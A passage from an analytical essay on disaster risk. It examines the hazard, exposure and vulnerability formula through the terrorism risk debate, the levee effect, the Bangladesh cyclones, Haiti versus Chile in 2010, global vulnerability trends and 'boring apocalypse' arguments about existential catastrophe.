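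Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), who had defended expected loss as a useful first indicator in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability, whether of a terrorist attack or an earthquake, depends on what the person estimating it knows. Two of the team, Ezell and Collins (2011), replied to the criticism in *Letter to the Editor*. According to Brown and Cox's answer, Ezell and Collins objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, that toy examples do not prove the proposed alternatives would work at full scale, and that the critics had repackaged limitations the 2010 paper acknowledged.

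Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. They defended the toy examples by arguing that a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also argued that experts predict political conflict badly, citing research that Philip Tetlock published in 2005. In Tetlock's later tournaments, some forecasters comfortably beat chance, but they were not predicting the actions of an opponent who could read their forecasts.

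Both sides are partly right. A counterexample shows that the formula can misdirect a budget, but not how often this happens in practice, and neither of Brown and Cox's articles tests the two approaches on a real defence budget. In the example with plans A and B, expected loss gives the right answer once the defender uses the right probabilities. There is a 60 per cent chance of an attack on B, which is certain to succeed, and a 40 per cent chance of an attack on A, which has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model an attacker's future knowledge in this way. The problem is more serious when the attacker responds to the defence, because the probabilities then depend on which defence is chosen, and no single risk score can rank the defences.

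When the defender can't tell what the attacker will learn, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss under the worst plausible set of probabilities. However, planning for the worst case can mean accepting a higher expected loss. In *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, Eisenberg and Alderson (2026) compare ways to protect a power grid that faces three kinds of blackout. One has a 10 per cent chance and leaves 15 megawatt-hours of demand unmet, one has a 5 per cent chance and leaves 20, and one has a 0.1 per cent chance and leaves 1,000. Preventing the most frequent blackout lowers the expected loss furthest, from 3.5 to 2 megawatt-hours. Preventing the rarest lowers it only to 2.5, but cuts the worst case from 1,000 to 20. Better estimates would not settle which of these the defender should minimise, and that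 is part of the dispute. A worst-case analysis also depends heavily on which cases count as plausible, since adding one far-fetched scenario can determine the whole plan. Eisenberg and Alderson consider the disagreement between the two approaches still unresolved after decades.

### Building behind levees

Brown and Cox say that natural hazards have no comparable limitation, and the National Research Council committee rated the US government's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes as near the state of the art. Although rivers don't adapt to levees, the banks built to hold back the water, people consider levees when deciding where to build houses. The committee listed this among the deeper uncertainties in flood risk, because better protection attracts building to the flood plain and so increases the damage when a flood does come. The American geographer Gilbert White described the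 pattern in 1945, and later researchers named it the levee effect.

There is fairly good evidence that levees attract building, at least in the United States. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compared changes in house building between places that gained a levee and places that did not. New levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50 per cent, and the effect lasted for decades, although it faded.

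*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* combined records of thousands of American levees with about 70 years of land-use maps. After a levee went up, urban expansion on the flood plain sped up by 62 per cent, compared with 29 per cent in the surrounding county. Some of that growth would have come anyway, so the gap between the two figures is a better guide to the levee's effect than the 62 per cent. Even the gap may overstate the effect, since towns that expect to grow have more reason to ask for a levee. The effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, which the paper links to laws that restrict building on flood plains. If that explanation is right, governments can prevent the levee effect.

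The effect on population is less certain. In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) followed American neighbourhoods for decades after the Flood Control Act of 1936, which began the largest levee-building programme in the country's history. House prices rose behind the levees relative to nearby unprotected areas, but population density rose or fell depending on how they set up the analysis. Exposure measured in dollars can therefore grow without more people living in areas that could flood.

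Few of these findings show that a levee increases total risk. Suppose a flood plain has 1,000 houses, each with a one-in-20 chance of flooding in any year, and the number of houses grows by 1 per cent a year. After 50 years it would have about 1,645 houses, of which 82 would flood each year on average. If a levee cut the chance of flooding to one in 100 but raised growth to 1.5 per cent a year, the plain would have about 2,105 houses, of which 21 would flood each year on average. Even if each flooded house suffered twice the damage, because water pours through a breach faster and deeper than it rises over a bank, the expected damage would be about half that without the levee. The extra building offsets part of the levee's benefit. But when a flood does come, it reaches more houses at once, and many of the residents will never have seen one.

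A study of the Sny levee system, on the Mississippi in Illinois, found that the levees prevent about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farms, UC Davis reported. But they raise the risk of damage for up to a third of the homes behind them, because a failure would be so destructive. For those homes, the levees made floods rarer but increased the fraction lost in a flood by more than enough to cancel the benefit.

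A levee can also raise the hazard for other people, because the water it keeps out of one place may flow to another. Bradt and Aldy (2023) found that levees lowered the value of affected homes nearby by 1 per cent. House prices reflect what buyers believe about floods, so the true harm could be larger or smaller. Bradt and Aldy also found that protected homes did not gain more in value than the levees cost to build, though that comparison leaves out farms and factories.

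Protection can have such effects even without physical structures. American flood maps draw a line around the area of high risk, and people outside it need not buy flood insurance or meet strict building rules. In *How the 'Safe Development Paradox' Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, published by ASFPM, the association of US floodplain managers, the researcher Sanchez says this makes it cheaper to live just outside the line. New houses cluster there, although floods can extend beyond it.

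Most studies of the levee effect come from rich countries, especially the United States. Many count only the people and property behind the levees, so they show changes in exposure but not whether residents have become less prepared and therefore more vulnerable.

Economists use the term moral hazard when people take less care to avoid a loss because someone else will bear part of it. Building behind a levee creates this problem when taxpayers elsewhere pay for the levee and the repairs. But if a family moves to a flood plain made safer by a levee to be near work, and pays the full cost of living there, it has gained from the levee, and the rise in exposure partly reflects that gain.

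The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used flood plains as an example in 1977 to show why governments need to bind themselves to rules. A government might prefer that nobody built on a certain flood plain, but once houses are there it will want to protect them. Builders know this, so they build unless the law forbids it, and the government then puts up levees. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulations, a government that cannot commit to a long-term plan builds a much larger levee system than one that can, and three to four times as many people move onto the flood plain. These figures come from a model fitted to American data, because no two real governments differ only in whether they can commit.

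Brown and Cox suspect moral hazard in terrorism as well. They argue that by backing terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the owners of power grids and pipelines less reason to make them robust, which may have left more attractive targets. The reasoning is sound, but they don't measure how much less the owners spent.

### Is a missing defence a hazard or a vulnerability?

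Whether a levee affects hazard or vulnerability also depends on how the terms are defined. The National Research Council committee counted the chance that a levee fails as vulnerability. In New Orleans in 2005, Hurricane Katrina drove water over the top of some defences, while others collapsed at lower water levels than they were designed for, because the soil beneath them was weaker than expected. Under the committee's definition, both failures count as vulnerability. A hydrologist might equally call the water in the streets the hazard, and say that a good levee makes that hazard less likely.

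The same thing happens with an asteroid that has a one-in-1,000 chance of striking the Earth and would kill 10 million people, for an expected loss of 10,000 deaths. A spacecraft that could deflect it four times out of five would lower that to 2,000. An analyst can say that the spacecraft cuts the hazard to one in 5,000, or that the hazard remains one in 1,000 and the spacecraft makes humanity a fifth as vulnerable to it. Either description gives 2,000 expected deaths, but using both would count the spacecraft twice and wrongly give 400.

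The choice of label does no harm in a calculation, as long as the analyst counts each defence once. It matters far more in an argument about which factor people neglect. If every missing defence is a vulnerability, nearly every preventable death is due to vulnerability by definition. Saying that vulnerability deserves more attention then doesn't help anyone decide whether to buy spacecraft or food stores.

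A workable rule is to define the hazard as the event that would begin the harm, such as an asteroid's impact rather than its approach, or water in the street rather than a high river. Under this rule, deflection and levees reduce the hazard, evacuation reduces exposure, and strong houses and food stores reduce vulnerability. Some measures still reduce two factors. Quarantine lowers exposure because fewer people come into contact with a virus, but for a town the virus has not yet entered, it also lowers the hazard by making an outbreak less likely.

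In Radix's *Unnatural hazards*, the disaster researcher Ilan Kelman argues that if disasters are not natural because people create the vulnerability, then many hazards are not natural either, because people shape those too. Overuse of water can cause a drought, engineering works change how deep and fast a river runs, and land use affects where fires and landslides start. He extends the argument to inaction. People know of ways to deflect an asteroid, so if one struck because nobody had prepared to do so, that would be partly a human failure.

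This is a good reason not to treat the hazard as fixed. It also explains some of the correlation between factors, since the same poverty or bad planning can make a slope unstable and the houses on it weak. Kelman also questions whether the idea of a hazard is needed at all, but his argument works equally well in reverse. He reasons that an earthquake that can hurt nobody is just an earthquake, so there is no hazard without vulnerability, and we might as well say that the disaster is the vulnerability. A weak house that nothing ever shakes also hurts nobody, but nobody would conclude from this that the disaster is the earthquake.

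Kelman allows some exceptions, including gamma-ray bursts, ice ages and vast outpourings of lava. He accepts that these would be natural disasters, because people can do little to affect or avoid them, or to reduce the whole planet's vulnerability to them. He thereby concedes that an event can be so severe that differences in vulnerability hardly matter. That is difficult to express without a separate word for the hazard.

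### What "×" means if nobody multiplies

Many people who use the formula would reply that they never meant it as arithmetic, and *At Risk* calls its version a "pseudo-equation". On this reading, the multiplication sign means that a disaster needs all the factors and that the harm from one depends on the others. The National Research Council committee similarly found the general framework of threat, vulnerability and consequence suitable for breaking risk into parts, although it rejected the product for terrorism.

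Treating the formula as a checklist avoids most of the objections above, because a checklist doesn't multiply the factors and so doesn't need to account for their covariance. It is still useful because it reminds people to look beyond the hazard.

Knowing that hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact is not enough to decide which one to reduce. Many functions never fall when a factor rises and equal zero when any factor is zero. The product is one, and the minimum, in which risk equals the smallest factor, is another. Leaving exposure aside, suppose hazard scores 0.8 and vulnerability 0.2. Under the product, risk is 0.16, and halving either factor lowers it to 0.08. Under the minimum, risk is 0.2. Halving vulnerability lowers it to 0.1, but halving the hazard to 0.4 changes nothing. If halving the hazard costs less than halving vulnerability, it is therefore the better choice under the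 product but has no benefit under the minimum.

If "×" means only that the factors interact, the formula implies that a fragile society suffers more from a given shock than a robust one. It doesn't imply that halving vulnerability is as good as halving the hazard, or that a small shock to a fragile society is as dangerous as a large shock to a robust one. Estimating how much more the fragile society suffers, or how large a shock would bring it down, requires evidence about how losses rise as shocks become more severe.

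## What lower vulnerability has achieved in real disasters

Bangladesh is the best-known case of a poor country that greatly reduced its deaths from one kind of hazard. Four cyclones mark the change.

| Cyclone | Strength | Deaths in Bangladesh | Cyclone shelters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | Similar to Sidr | 300,000 to 500,000 | 42 |
| Gorky, 1991 | Category 4 of 5 | About 139,000 | Only two in five usable |
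| Sidr, 2007 | Category 4 of 5 | 3,406, or 4,234 with the missing | 1,500 to 3,500 |
| Amphan, 2020 | Winds of 260 km/h at sea, 155 km/h at landfall | 26 | More than 12,000 |

The World Bank (2013) gives the lower figure for 1970 and rates Sidr as powerful as the 1970 storm. *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, by Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, gives the higher figure. By either figure, deaths fell at least seventyfold between two storms of similar strength, although the country's population had roughly doubled.

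In 1970 the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society started a preparedness programme, which now sends out more than 20,000 volunteers with megaphones when a cyclone approaches. The government built shelters that hold up to 5,000 people each, and about 4,000 kilometres of embankments surround the coast and islands. ReliefWeb's *Bangladesh*, a final report on Cyclone Amphan, records that the authorities moved more than 2.4 million people into 14,636 permanent and temporary shelters before the storm. People also became less poor. PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) gives part of the credit to slow improvements in education, health and sanitation.

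The timing suggests that the warning programme alone did not cause the fall in deaths. It was already two decades old when Cyclone Gorky killed about 139,000 people, and flooding had put most of the shelters out of use. Deaths fell sharply between 1991 and 2007. According to ADRC, a disaster reduction centre in Japan, foreign aid paid for more shelters, an early warning system and better river banks during that period.

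Haque and colleagues say there is no scientific evidence on exactly how much the shelters, embankments or awareness campaigns each reduced deaths. They report that death rates can be twice as high among people without a sturdy building to shelter in. If that is typical, shelters explain only a twofold difference in death rates, far short of seventyfold. Households with a radio also had lower death rates, but they were probably better off in other ways too. Haque and colleagues still write that the measures appear to have saved "millions of lives". That is hard to believe, because by their own count cyclones killed 718,000 people in Bangladesh over fifty years, most of them in 1970.

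Some of the fall in deaths came from differences between the storms. Sidr came ashore in the south-west, where mangrove forest absorbed much of its force, and it differed from Gorky in time of landfall and in how long the wind and surge lasted. Amphan struck India first, and BenarNews' *Deadly Cyclone Amphan Batters Bangladesh, West Bengal* quotes the head of Bangladesh's weather service as explaining that the wind had dropped before the storm arrived. Preliminary reports in DevelopmentAid's *Cyclone Amphan affects 10 million people amid COVID-19 in Bangladesh* put the number of Bangladeshis affected at about 10 million, compared with 8.9 million for Sidr. Deaths per person affected were therefore about 150 times lower in 2020 than in 2007, but a good part of that gap reflects a difference in hazard.

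According to the World Bank, 14 women died for every man in the 1970 cyclone, and by 2007 the ratio had fallen to 5 to 1. A weaker storm surge might kill fewer people, but it would not obviously reduce women's share of the deaths. The ratio more likely fell because of changes in who heard the warnings and who felt able to leave home.

Neighbouring countries serve as a rough control. *Declining vulnerability to river floods and the global benefits of adaptation* (Jongman, Winsemius and colleagues, 2015) describes two similar cyclones in eastern India. The first killed more than 10,000 people in 1999. The second, in 2013, reached a larger population but killed fewer than 50, after the region had set up a disaster authority, shelters and early warnings. In Myanmar, where Cyclone Nargis struck six months after Sidr, more than 140,000 people died or went missing. Foreign forecasters had warned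 of it days ahead, but the warning did not reach most people in danger. So the fall in deaths was not simply due to milder storms across the Bay of Bengal.

Shelters lower vulnerability, and moving people inland lowers exposure. But most of the statistical studies below count everyone who lives in the affected area as exposed, so both measures appear in their results as lower vulnerability.

### Haiti and Chile, 2010

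A magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti on 12 January 2010, and a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, which released about 500 times as much energy, struck Chile on 27 February. Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath* gives 222,570 deaths in Haiti and 562 in Chile, a ratio of about 400 to 1. Estimates of Haiti's toll range from below 100,000 to above 300,000, but even the lowest is far higher than Chile's. Commentators often attribute the difference to building codes, which Chile enforced and Haiti hardly had.

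However, magnitude is a poor guide to the hazard each population faced, because it measures the energy released at the fault, not the shaking under people's houses. Haiti's earthquake began 25 kilometres from the capital, Port-au-Prince, at a depth of 13 kilometres. Chile's began offshore, away from large towns. EARTH Magazine's *Chile's quake larger but less destructive than Haiti's* gives its depth as 25 kilometres, and Lawrence Journal-World's *Tale of 2 quakes* gives 21 miles, or about 34 kilometres. Shaking weakens with distance, so both the location and the depth favoured Chile.

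The extra energy of a giant earthquake also does less harm than its size suggests. A seismologist explains in Scientific American's *Why Chile fared better than Haiti* that much of this energy goes into slow vibrations that spread over a wider area, rather than the vibrations of about one cycle a second that are best at knocking down walls. Maps of shaking intensity compiled by the magazine GOOD show that the most violent shaking reached more people in Haiti than in Chile.

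Nobody can say exactly from two earthquakes how much of the 400-to-1 gap in deaths between Haiti and Chile was due to buildings. If, purely for illustration, ten times as many Haitians as Chileans experienced equally violent shaking, distance and depth would explain a factor of ten, and buildings, rescue and medical care would explain the other factor of 40. If the difference in exposure was thirtyfold, the remaining factor would be about 13. The gap in deaths from shaking alone was larger than 400 to 1, because the tsunami caused about half of the deaths in Chile.

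Stark (2010), in *Why Haiti Suffered More Than Chile*, ranked population density, distance and depth as the most important factors, though he added that the countries in most danger also have the least money for protection. A geophysicist quoted by EARTH Magazine thought that Chile's building codes had probably saved thousands of lives. Both may be right, because thousands of lives is a large number compared with Chile's toll of 562 but only a few per cent of the difference between the two countries' death tolls.

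### Which countries lose the most people

A larger sample can separate exposure from vulnerability better than a pair of earthquakes can. Dao and Peduzzi (2004), in *Global evaluation of human risk and vulnerability to natural hazards*, describe the regressions behind the Disaster Risk Index, which they helped to build for the UN Development Programme. They took deaths from 1980 to 2000 from EM-DAT, a public disaster database, and mapped how many people each hazard reached in an average year in each country. They then fitted

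K = C × E^a × V₁^b × V₂^c

where K is the number killed, E is the yearly number of people exposed (which already includes how often the hazard strikes), V₁ and V₂ are social indicators, and C is a constant. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, and ordinary regression finds the exponents. They tested 38 candidate indicators and kept those that best explained deaths from each hazard.

| Hazard | Deaths if exposure doubles | Indicators kept | Share of variation explained |
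|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclones | × 1.5 | Human development, share of land under crops | 0.85 |
| Droughts | × 2.4 | Access to improved water | 0.78 |
| Earthquakes | × 2.4 | Urban growth | 0.54 |
| Floods | × 1.7 | Income per head, population density | 0.69 |

Doubling exposure does not double deaths in every row, as it would if the simple risk formula held exactly. But exposure is hard to measure, and errors in measuring it tend to lower the exponent. For floods, for example, the team had to treat whole river basins as flooded. The regression therefore supports the general shape of the formula but doesn't confirm that deaths are strictly proportional to exposure.

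Vulnerability has a large effect on deaths in these results. In the cyclone equation, a country that rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, would have about 82 per cent fewer deaths at the same exposure. In the flood equation, doubling income per head lowers deaths by about 27 per cent. But exposure was the most significant factor for every hazard except drought, partly because it varies so much between a small island and China.

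These are correlations between countries. Dao and Peduzzi point out that frequent disasters may keep a country poor as well as result from its poverty, and they advise against using the equations for prediction. Picking the best of 38 indicators to explain cyclone deaths in 33 countries will also produce a good fit partly by chance. Dao and Peduzzi also left Honduras and Nicaragua out of the cyclone model because Hurricane Mitch had killed far more people there than the model could explain, and dropped Mozambique and Sudan from the drought model because war may have caused the hunger. These exclusions matter most to anyone interested in global catastrophe, because they are the cases in which an extreme storm or a conflict overwhelmed the usual relationship.

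### Have people become less vulnerable over time?

Jongman and colleagues turned the risk formula round to measure vulnerability directly:

vulnerability = reported loss ÷ (hazard × exposure)

The researchers fed daily weather records for 1980 to 2010 into a model of the world's rivers and mapped the land that would have flooded each year, in squares about a kilometre across. They overlaid maps of population and economic output to estimate how many people and how much GDP were exposed, and took data on deaths and damage from the reinsurer Munich Re. On average, 123 million people were exposed each year. That number was rising, and exposed GDP rose faster. Yet between 1990 and 2010, both the share of exposed people who died and the share of exposed GDP lost fell by more than half. By the end of that period, floods killed about 40 in every million people exposed. The death rate in low-income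 countries was still 17 times that in high-income ones.

Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, studied a wider set of seven hazards, including storms, heatwaves and droughts. They took 16,412 events from the Munich Re database for 1980 to 2016, drew a circle around each, and divided deaths by the population inside and damage by the GDP inside. Between 1980–89 and 2007–16 the average death rate fell about 6.5-fold and the loss rate nearly fivefold, with most of the fall coming early. The trend barely changed when they varied the circles' radius from 50 to 400 kilometres. Poorer countries improved faster, but their death rate was still 4.4 times that of richer ones.

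Recorded annual deaths did not fall over the same period, and damage rose by about $2.6 billion a year. Growing exposure is the usual explanation, and it is partly right. The World Economic Forum's *Millions more people have been exposed to floods since 2000* (2021) reports that the population of areas where satellites had detected floods grew by 58 to 86 million between 2000 and 2015, raising the share of the world's population exposed by 20 to 24 per cent.

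But the world's population grew by only about half between the two decades, too little to offset a 6.5-fold improvement. The number of recorded events roughly tripled on Formetta and Feyen's trend line. If many of the additional entries are small disasters that nobody would have recorded in 1982, they add low death rates to the later years and lower the average without anyone having become safer. Formetta and Feyen's result is sensitive to this because they took the median death rate for each year, so better records probably explain some of the 6.5-fold fall. Incomplete early records would have the opposite effect on the result from Jongman and colleagues, who divided all reported deaths by modelled exposure. Missing events would make early death rates look too low, so the true fall could be steeper than they found.

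The measured fall in vulnerability depends partly on how vulnerability is defined. The flood maps assume that no levees exist, so a town kept dry by a levee counts as exposed but not vulnerable. Under the rule that a levee reduces the hazard, some of that fall is really a fall in hazard. The maps are also a rough guide to real floods. Modelled exposure has a correlation of only 0.39 with deaths, and North Korea's reported losses in 1995 were fifteen times the GDP in the modelled flood area.

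Satellite maps avoid both difficulties because they show where the water went. Across 913 mapped floods between 2000 and 2018, reported deaths and damage did not fall significantly as a share of the people and property in the flooded area, either worldwide or within any income group. Only about one in seven of the floods in the Munich Re database could be matched to a map, and satellites miss most flash floods. Still, the result fits the levelling off that Formetta and Feyen saw and suggests that most of the fall in vulnerability came before 2000.

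Jonkman, Curran and Bouwer analysed EM-DAT records for 1975 to 2022 in *Floods have become less deadly*. According to a summary by ClimateChangePost, they found that flood mortality fell in middle-income countries, showed no trend in rich ones, and rose in low-income ones after 2000, perhaps because people too poor to protect themselves had moved onto flood plains.

The most recent estimate, published by the climate scientist B. B. Cael in December 2025, is more encouraging, at least for Asia. Cael analysed nearly 2,000 of the world's deadliest floods, storms and spells of extreme temperature since 1988, using a statistical model in which both the frequency of deadly events and the spread of their death tolls can change over time. Such a model suits data where a few events account for most of the deaths. Cael estimates that lower vulnerability to floods and storms in Asia saved about 350,000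 lives (95 per cent interval 220,000 to 560,000). Appell, in *A new look at trends in human deaths due to climate extremes*, gives this as a 40 per cent reduction in deaths. Better reporting of small disasters can't explain the result, because the Asian figures cover only events that killed at least 30 people, which are less likely to have gone unrecorded in the 1980s.

Cael's model measures the fall in deaths but not its cause, and it includes no data on shelters or warnings. Lower vulnerability is the most plausible explanation, since the population grew and there is little reason to think Asian storms became weaker. In Africa, however, deadly floods and storms became more frequent, mainly because more people live where floods occur, and deaths from extreme temperatures increased in Europe, according to the University of Chicago's *What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths*.

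Heat is also the clearest exception in Formetta and Feyen's data, where richer countries appear more vulnerable to it than poorer ones. Poor countries probably record few of their heat deaths. But wealth did not protect people who were unprepared for heat in Europe in 2003, when a heatwave killed about 68,000 people, or in Russia in 2010, when another killed about 56,000.

### The same place, struck twice

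Comparing two floods in the same river basin avoids many of the differences between countries that complicate the global studies. The first such comparison, *Adaptation to flood risk*, led by Heidi Kreibich, examined eight pairs of floods and identified lower vulnerability as the key to reducing damage. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) then covered 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts from every inhabited continent. The two events in each pair were on average 16 years apart. Local researchers scored the change in hazard, exposure, vulnerability and impact from −2 (a large decrease) to +2 (a large increase).

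The larger sample changed the conclusion. Vulnerability had fallen in 80 per cent of the pairs, but for floods the change in impact was about equally correlated with changes in hazard (0.64), vulnerability (0.60) and exposure (0.55). For droughts, the change in impact was not significantly correlated with the change in vulnerability, possibly because a measure that helps one group of water users can harm another, as when irrigation drains a city's supply.

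The data are good evidence that vulnerability affects how much harm is done when the hazard stays the same. In eight pairs of events, the second was about as severe as the first but did less harm. Vulnerability had fallen in all eight pairs, and exposure had also fallen in five. On the Piura river in Peru, where the second flood was a little smaller, deaths fell from 366 in 1998 to 159 in 2017, although the towns had grown. By then Peru had longer-range forecasts, new disaster agencies and evacuation drills.

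The results were worse in the 18 pairs where the second event was larger. Impact rose in 11 of them, stayed the same in five and fell in two. In seven of the 18, the second event was much larger than the first, and Kreibich and colleagues call these "unprecedented". Impact rose in six of the seven and fell in none.

In 2014, Malmö in Sweden had a cloudburst of a size expected about once in 135 years. Sewers overflowed into basements, and damage reached €66 million, compared with €6 million in an earlier cloudburst of a size expected about once in 24 years. Cape Town added a dam after its 2003–04 drought and learned to restrict water demand, but the next drought lasted four years instead of two and almost emptied the reservoirs. Sewers, levees and reservoirs protect only up to the size of event they were designed for, so damage jumps when an event exceeds it. Governments also tend to build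 them after a disaster and design them for a similar one.

The two exceptions, where impact fell although the hazard had grown, were floods only somewhat larger than their predecessors.

| | Danube, Germany and Austria | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
| First flood | 2002: peak flow of 7,700 m³/s | 1995: 38 mm of rain in 4 hours |
| Second flood | 2013: peak flow of 10,100 m³/s | 2018: 45 mm of rain in 21 hours |
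| Damage | €4 billion, then €2.32 billion | €33.6 million, then €3.5 million |
| Money spent in between | About €3.6 billion | About €136 million on structures |

Both places reorganised their warning and emergency services and spent heavily on construction and forecasting. The Danube case is persuasive because the damage was 42 per cent lower even though the peak was 31 per cent higher. The Barcelona case is weaker evidence than it looks. The 2018 storm brought more rain than the 1995 one but lasted over five times as long, so its average intensity was less than a quarter as high. Unless it included short bursts as heavy as those of 1995, it may have been easier for the sewers to handle, because drains fail when water arrives faster than they can carry it away.

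The paired design has its own weaknesses. Researchers chose pairs for which they had good information, and the scores are judgements by people who already knew how each disaster had turned out. The first event of a pair often attracts study because it was unusually bad, so the next will tend to be milder whatever anyone does. Only three pairs had a change in vulnerability while hazard and exposure stayed the same. A higher impact in the second event also doesn't show that the management failed. Malmö's losses might have been even larger without the improvements, but comparing the storm with the earlier one can't show by how much.

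### Why the results do not carry over to global catastrophes

There is strong evidence that people can greatly reduce deaths from floods and storms of familiar size. The evidence comes from methods with different faults, and it is clearest for the Asian cyclones. The evidence on property is weaker, because evacuating people after a warning does not protect their houses. It remains unclear how much of the improvement came from deliberate measures and how much from rising incomes, since richer countries also buy better forecasts, hospitals and walls.

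A global catastrophe would be far outside the range of these data. Killing 10 per cent of humanity would mean more than 800 million deaths, over 1,600 times the highest estimate for the 1970 cyclone. Statisticians can sometimes extend a curve slightly beyond their data, but here the most extreme events fit worst. Hurricane Mitch did not fit the Disaster Risk Index, and none of the seven unprecedented floods and droughts did less harm than the earlier event it was compared with.

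Another difference is that Bangladesh learned from one cyclone how to prepare for the next, and people there could see that the shelters worked. Nobody can practice for a global catastrophe in that way, and an existential one would leave no survivors to apply the lesson.

The low death rates in the records also depended on help from outside the disaster area. Bangladesh's forecasters used American and Japanese satellite data, and foreign donors helped pay for the shelters. The Danube's emergency services worked across borders. This dependence matters in a global shock, even one that is mild in each place. A country that loses a tenth of its harvest can normally import the difference, and its low number of deaths will look like low vulnerability. If every country lost a tenth of its harvest in the same year, many would lack the foreign surplus they had relied on.

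## How a modest shock could become an existential catastrophe

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that an event too small to threaten humanity by itself could still cause an existential catastrophe if the world were vulnerable enough.

Liu and colleagues argue that an existential hazard, such as a huge asteroid, is sufficient for an existential catastrophe but not necessary, because slower and less direct routes could lead to the same outcome. Researchers who study only existential hazards will therefore miss some of the ways humanity could end. To identify these, Liu and colleagues add the word "existential" to each factor in the usual risk formula, hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

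| Version of the formula | Situation it describes |
|---|---|
| Existential hazard × vulnerability × exposure | An event that would end humanity or its prospects almost regardless of preparation |
| Hazard × existential vulnerability × exposure | An ordinary event that strikes societies unable to withstand it |
| Hazard × vulnerability × existential exposure | An ordinary event that reaches everyone, or something everyone needs |

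Every version needs a hazard to set off the collapse. The apocalypse is "boring" because that hazard isn't spectacular. It could be an event so minor that nobody notices it, or many minor events together.

Liu and colleagues cite popular histories by Jared Diamond and Niall Ferguson as evidence that small shocks can topple a vulnerable society. They add in a note that their formula is "not a mathematically valid equation" and only expresses how the variables are related. Their reasoning shows that a modest shock could in principle cause an existential catastrophe, but not how fragile the world would have to be or whether it is that fragile now.

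### Four kinds of vulnerability

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them.

| Kind | Why people are vulnerable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | They are human beings living in this part of the universe | People need air, water and food almost without interruption |
| Passive | Nobody has taken a precaution | The world has no warning system for supervolcanoes |
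| Active | People have acted without enough care | Farmers in many countries grow nearly identical staple crops, which one disease could destroy |
| Intended | Somebody keeps the weakness for a purpose | Nuclear powers keep missiles ready to launch on a warning that could be false |

Passive, active and intended vulnerabilities correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention. Liu and colleagues also divide the passive and active kinds into built, institutional and cultural vulnerabilities. A centralised power grid that a solar storm could disable is a built vulnerability, perverse incentives that stop officials from cooperating are an institutional one, and public distrust that hampers disaster relief is a cultural one. Liu and colleagues sort exposure into four parallel kinds.

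They expect law and policy to achieve more towards the bottom of the table. A parliament can't change people's need for water, for example, but it can pay for a warning system. This is doubtful for the last row, though, because a government that keeps missiles on alert to deter an enemy already knows about the danger and has decided to accept it.

Liu and colleagues also list the lack of an asteroid defence as a passive vulnerability, and groups that want to end the world as an intended one. Their claim that researchers neglect vulnerability therefore depends partly on counting unaddressed hazards as vulnerabilities.

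They concede that a few hazards are so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. One example is a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. A related case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would alter the laws of physics and end all chemistry. They classify humanity's dependence on the present laws of physics as an ontological vulnerability. This fits the formula, since the fraction lost would be 1, but nobody can lower that fraction.

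They also concede that remedies can create new risks, as a medical treatment can make a patient ill. Their examples of active vulnerabilities include one such remedy, spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere from aircraft. The spraying could cool the planet, but an interruption to it could do great damage.

### When removing a hazard brings only "symbolic" safety

Liu and colleagues warn that removing hazards one at a time may bring only "symbolic" safety. Governments might stop a pandemic and prevent a nuclear war, conclude that the danger had passed, and then see civilisation collapse from social strife or failing ecosystems a few decades later. A simple technical fix could also give politicians an excuse to avoid harder reforms.

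Suppose that five unrelated kinds of shock each occur once a century on average, and that any of them would bring down the world's power supply. The chance of a collapse within 50 years is then about 92 per cent. Eliminating one kind of shock would lower it only to 86 per cent, while a power supply that could survive half of all shocks, whatever their kind, would lower it to 71 per cent.

This supports the warning, but only because the five kinds of shock are equally common. If one kind accounted for four of the five shocks expected each century, eliminating it would lower the chance of collapse to 39 per cent, a much larger reduction than the stronger power supply achieves. So the warning applies best when many different events could set off the same collapse and none of them is much more common than the others.

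### Thresholds and shared systems

Vulnerability can't exceed 1, so a shock that reaches a million people can kill at most a million. A modest shock can endanger all eight billion people only if it spreads far beyond the people it first hits or breaks something everyone depends on. Since it does little direct damage, it must also push something past a threshold beyond which a little more stress does far more harm.

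Suppose a city's water pumps can run on stored diesel for three days when the power fails. A 70-hour blackout is a nuisance, but an 80-hour one leaves the city without water. If blackouts longer than three days come once in 20 years and those longer than six days once in 200 years, doubling the diesel store would make water loss ten times rarer. Halving the number of blackouts would make it only twice as rare. But if every serious blackout lasted ten days, the extra diesel would only delay the loss of water. Near a threshold, the rule that halving either the hazard or the vulnerability halves the risk no longer holds.

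For the harm to become global, thousands of cities would have to cross their thresholds at about the same time. The most likely cause would be the loss of something they share, and electricity is the leading candidate. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on which regions could best withstand a global catastrophe, notes that almost all infrastructure and industry relies on electricity. A long blackout across a continent or more would disrupt fertiliser production and the transport and storage of food.

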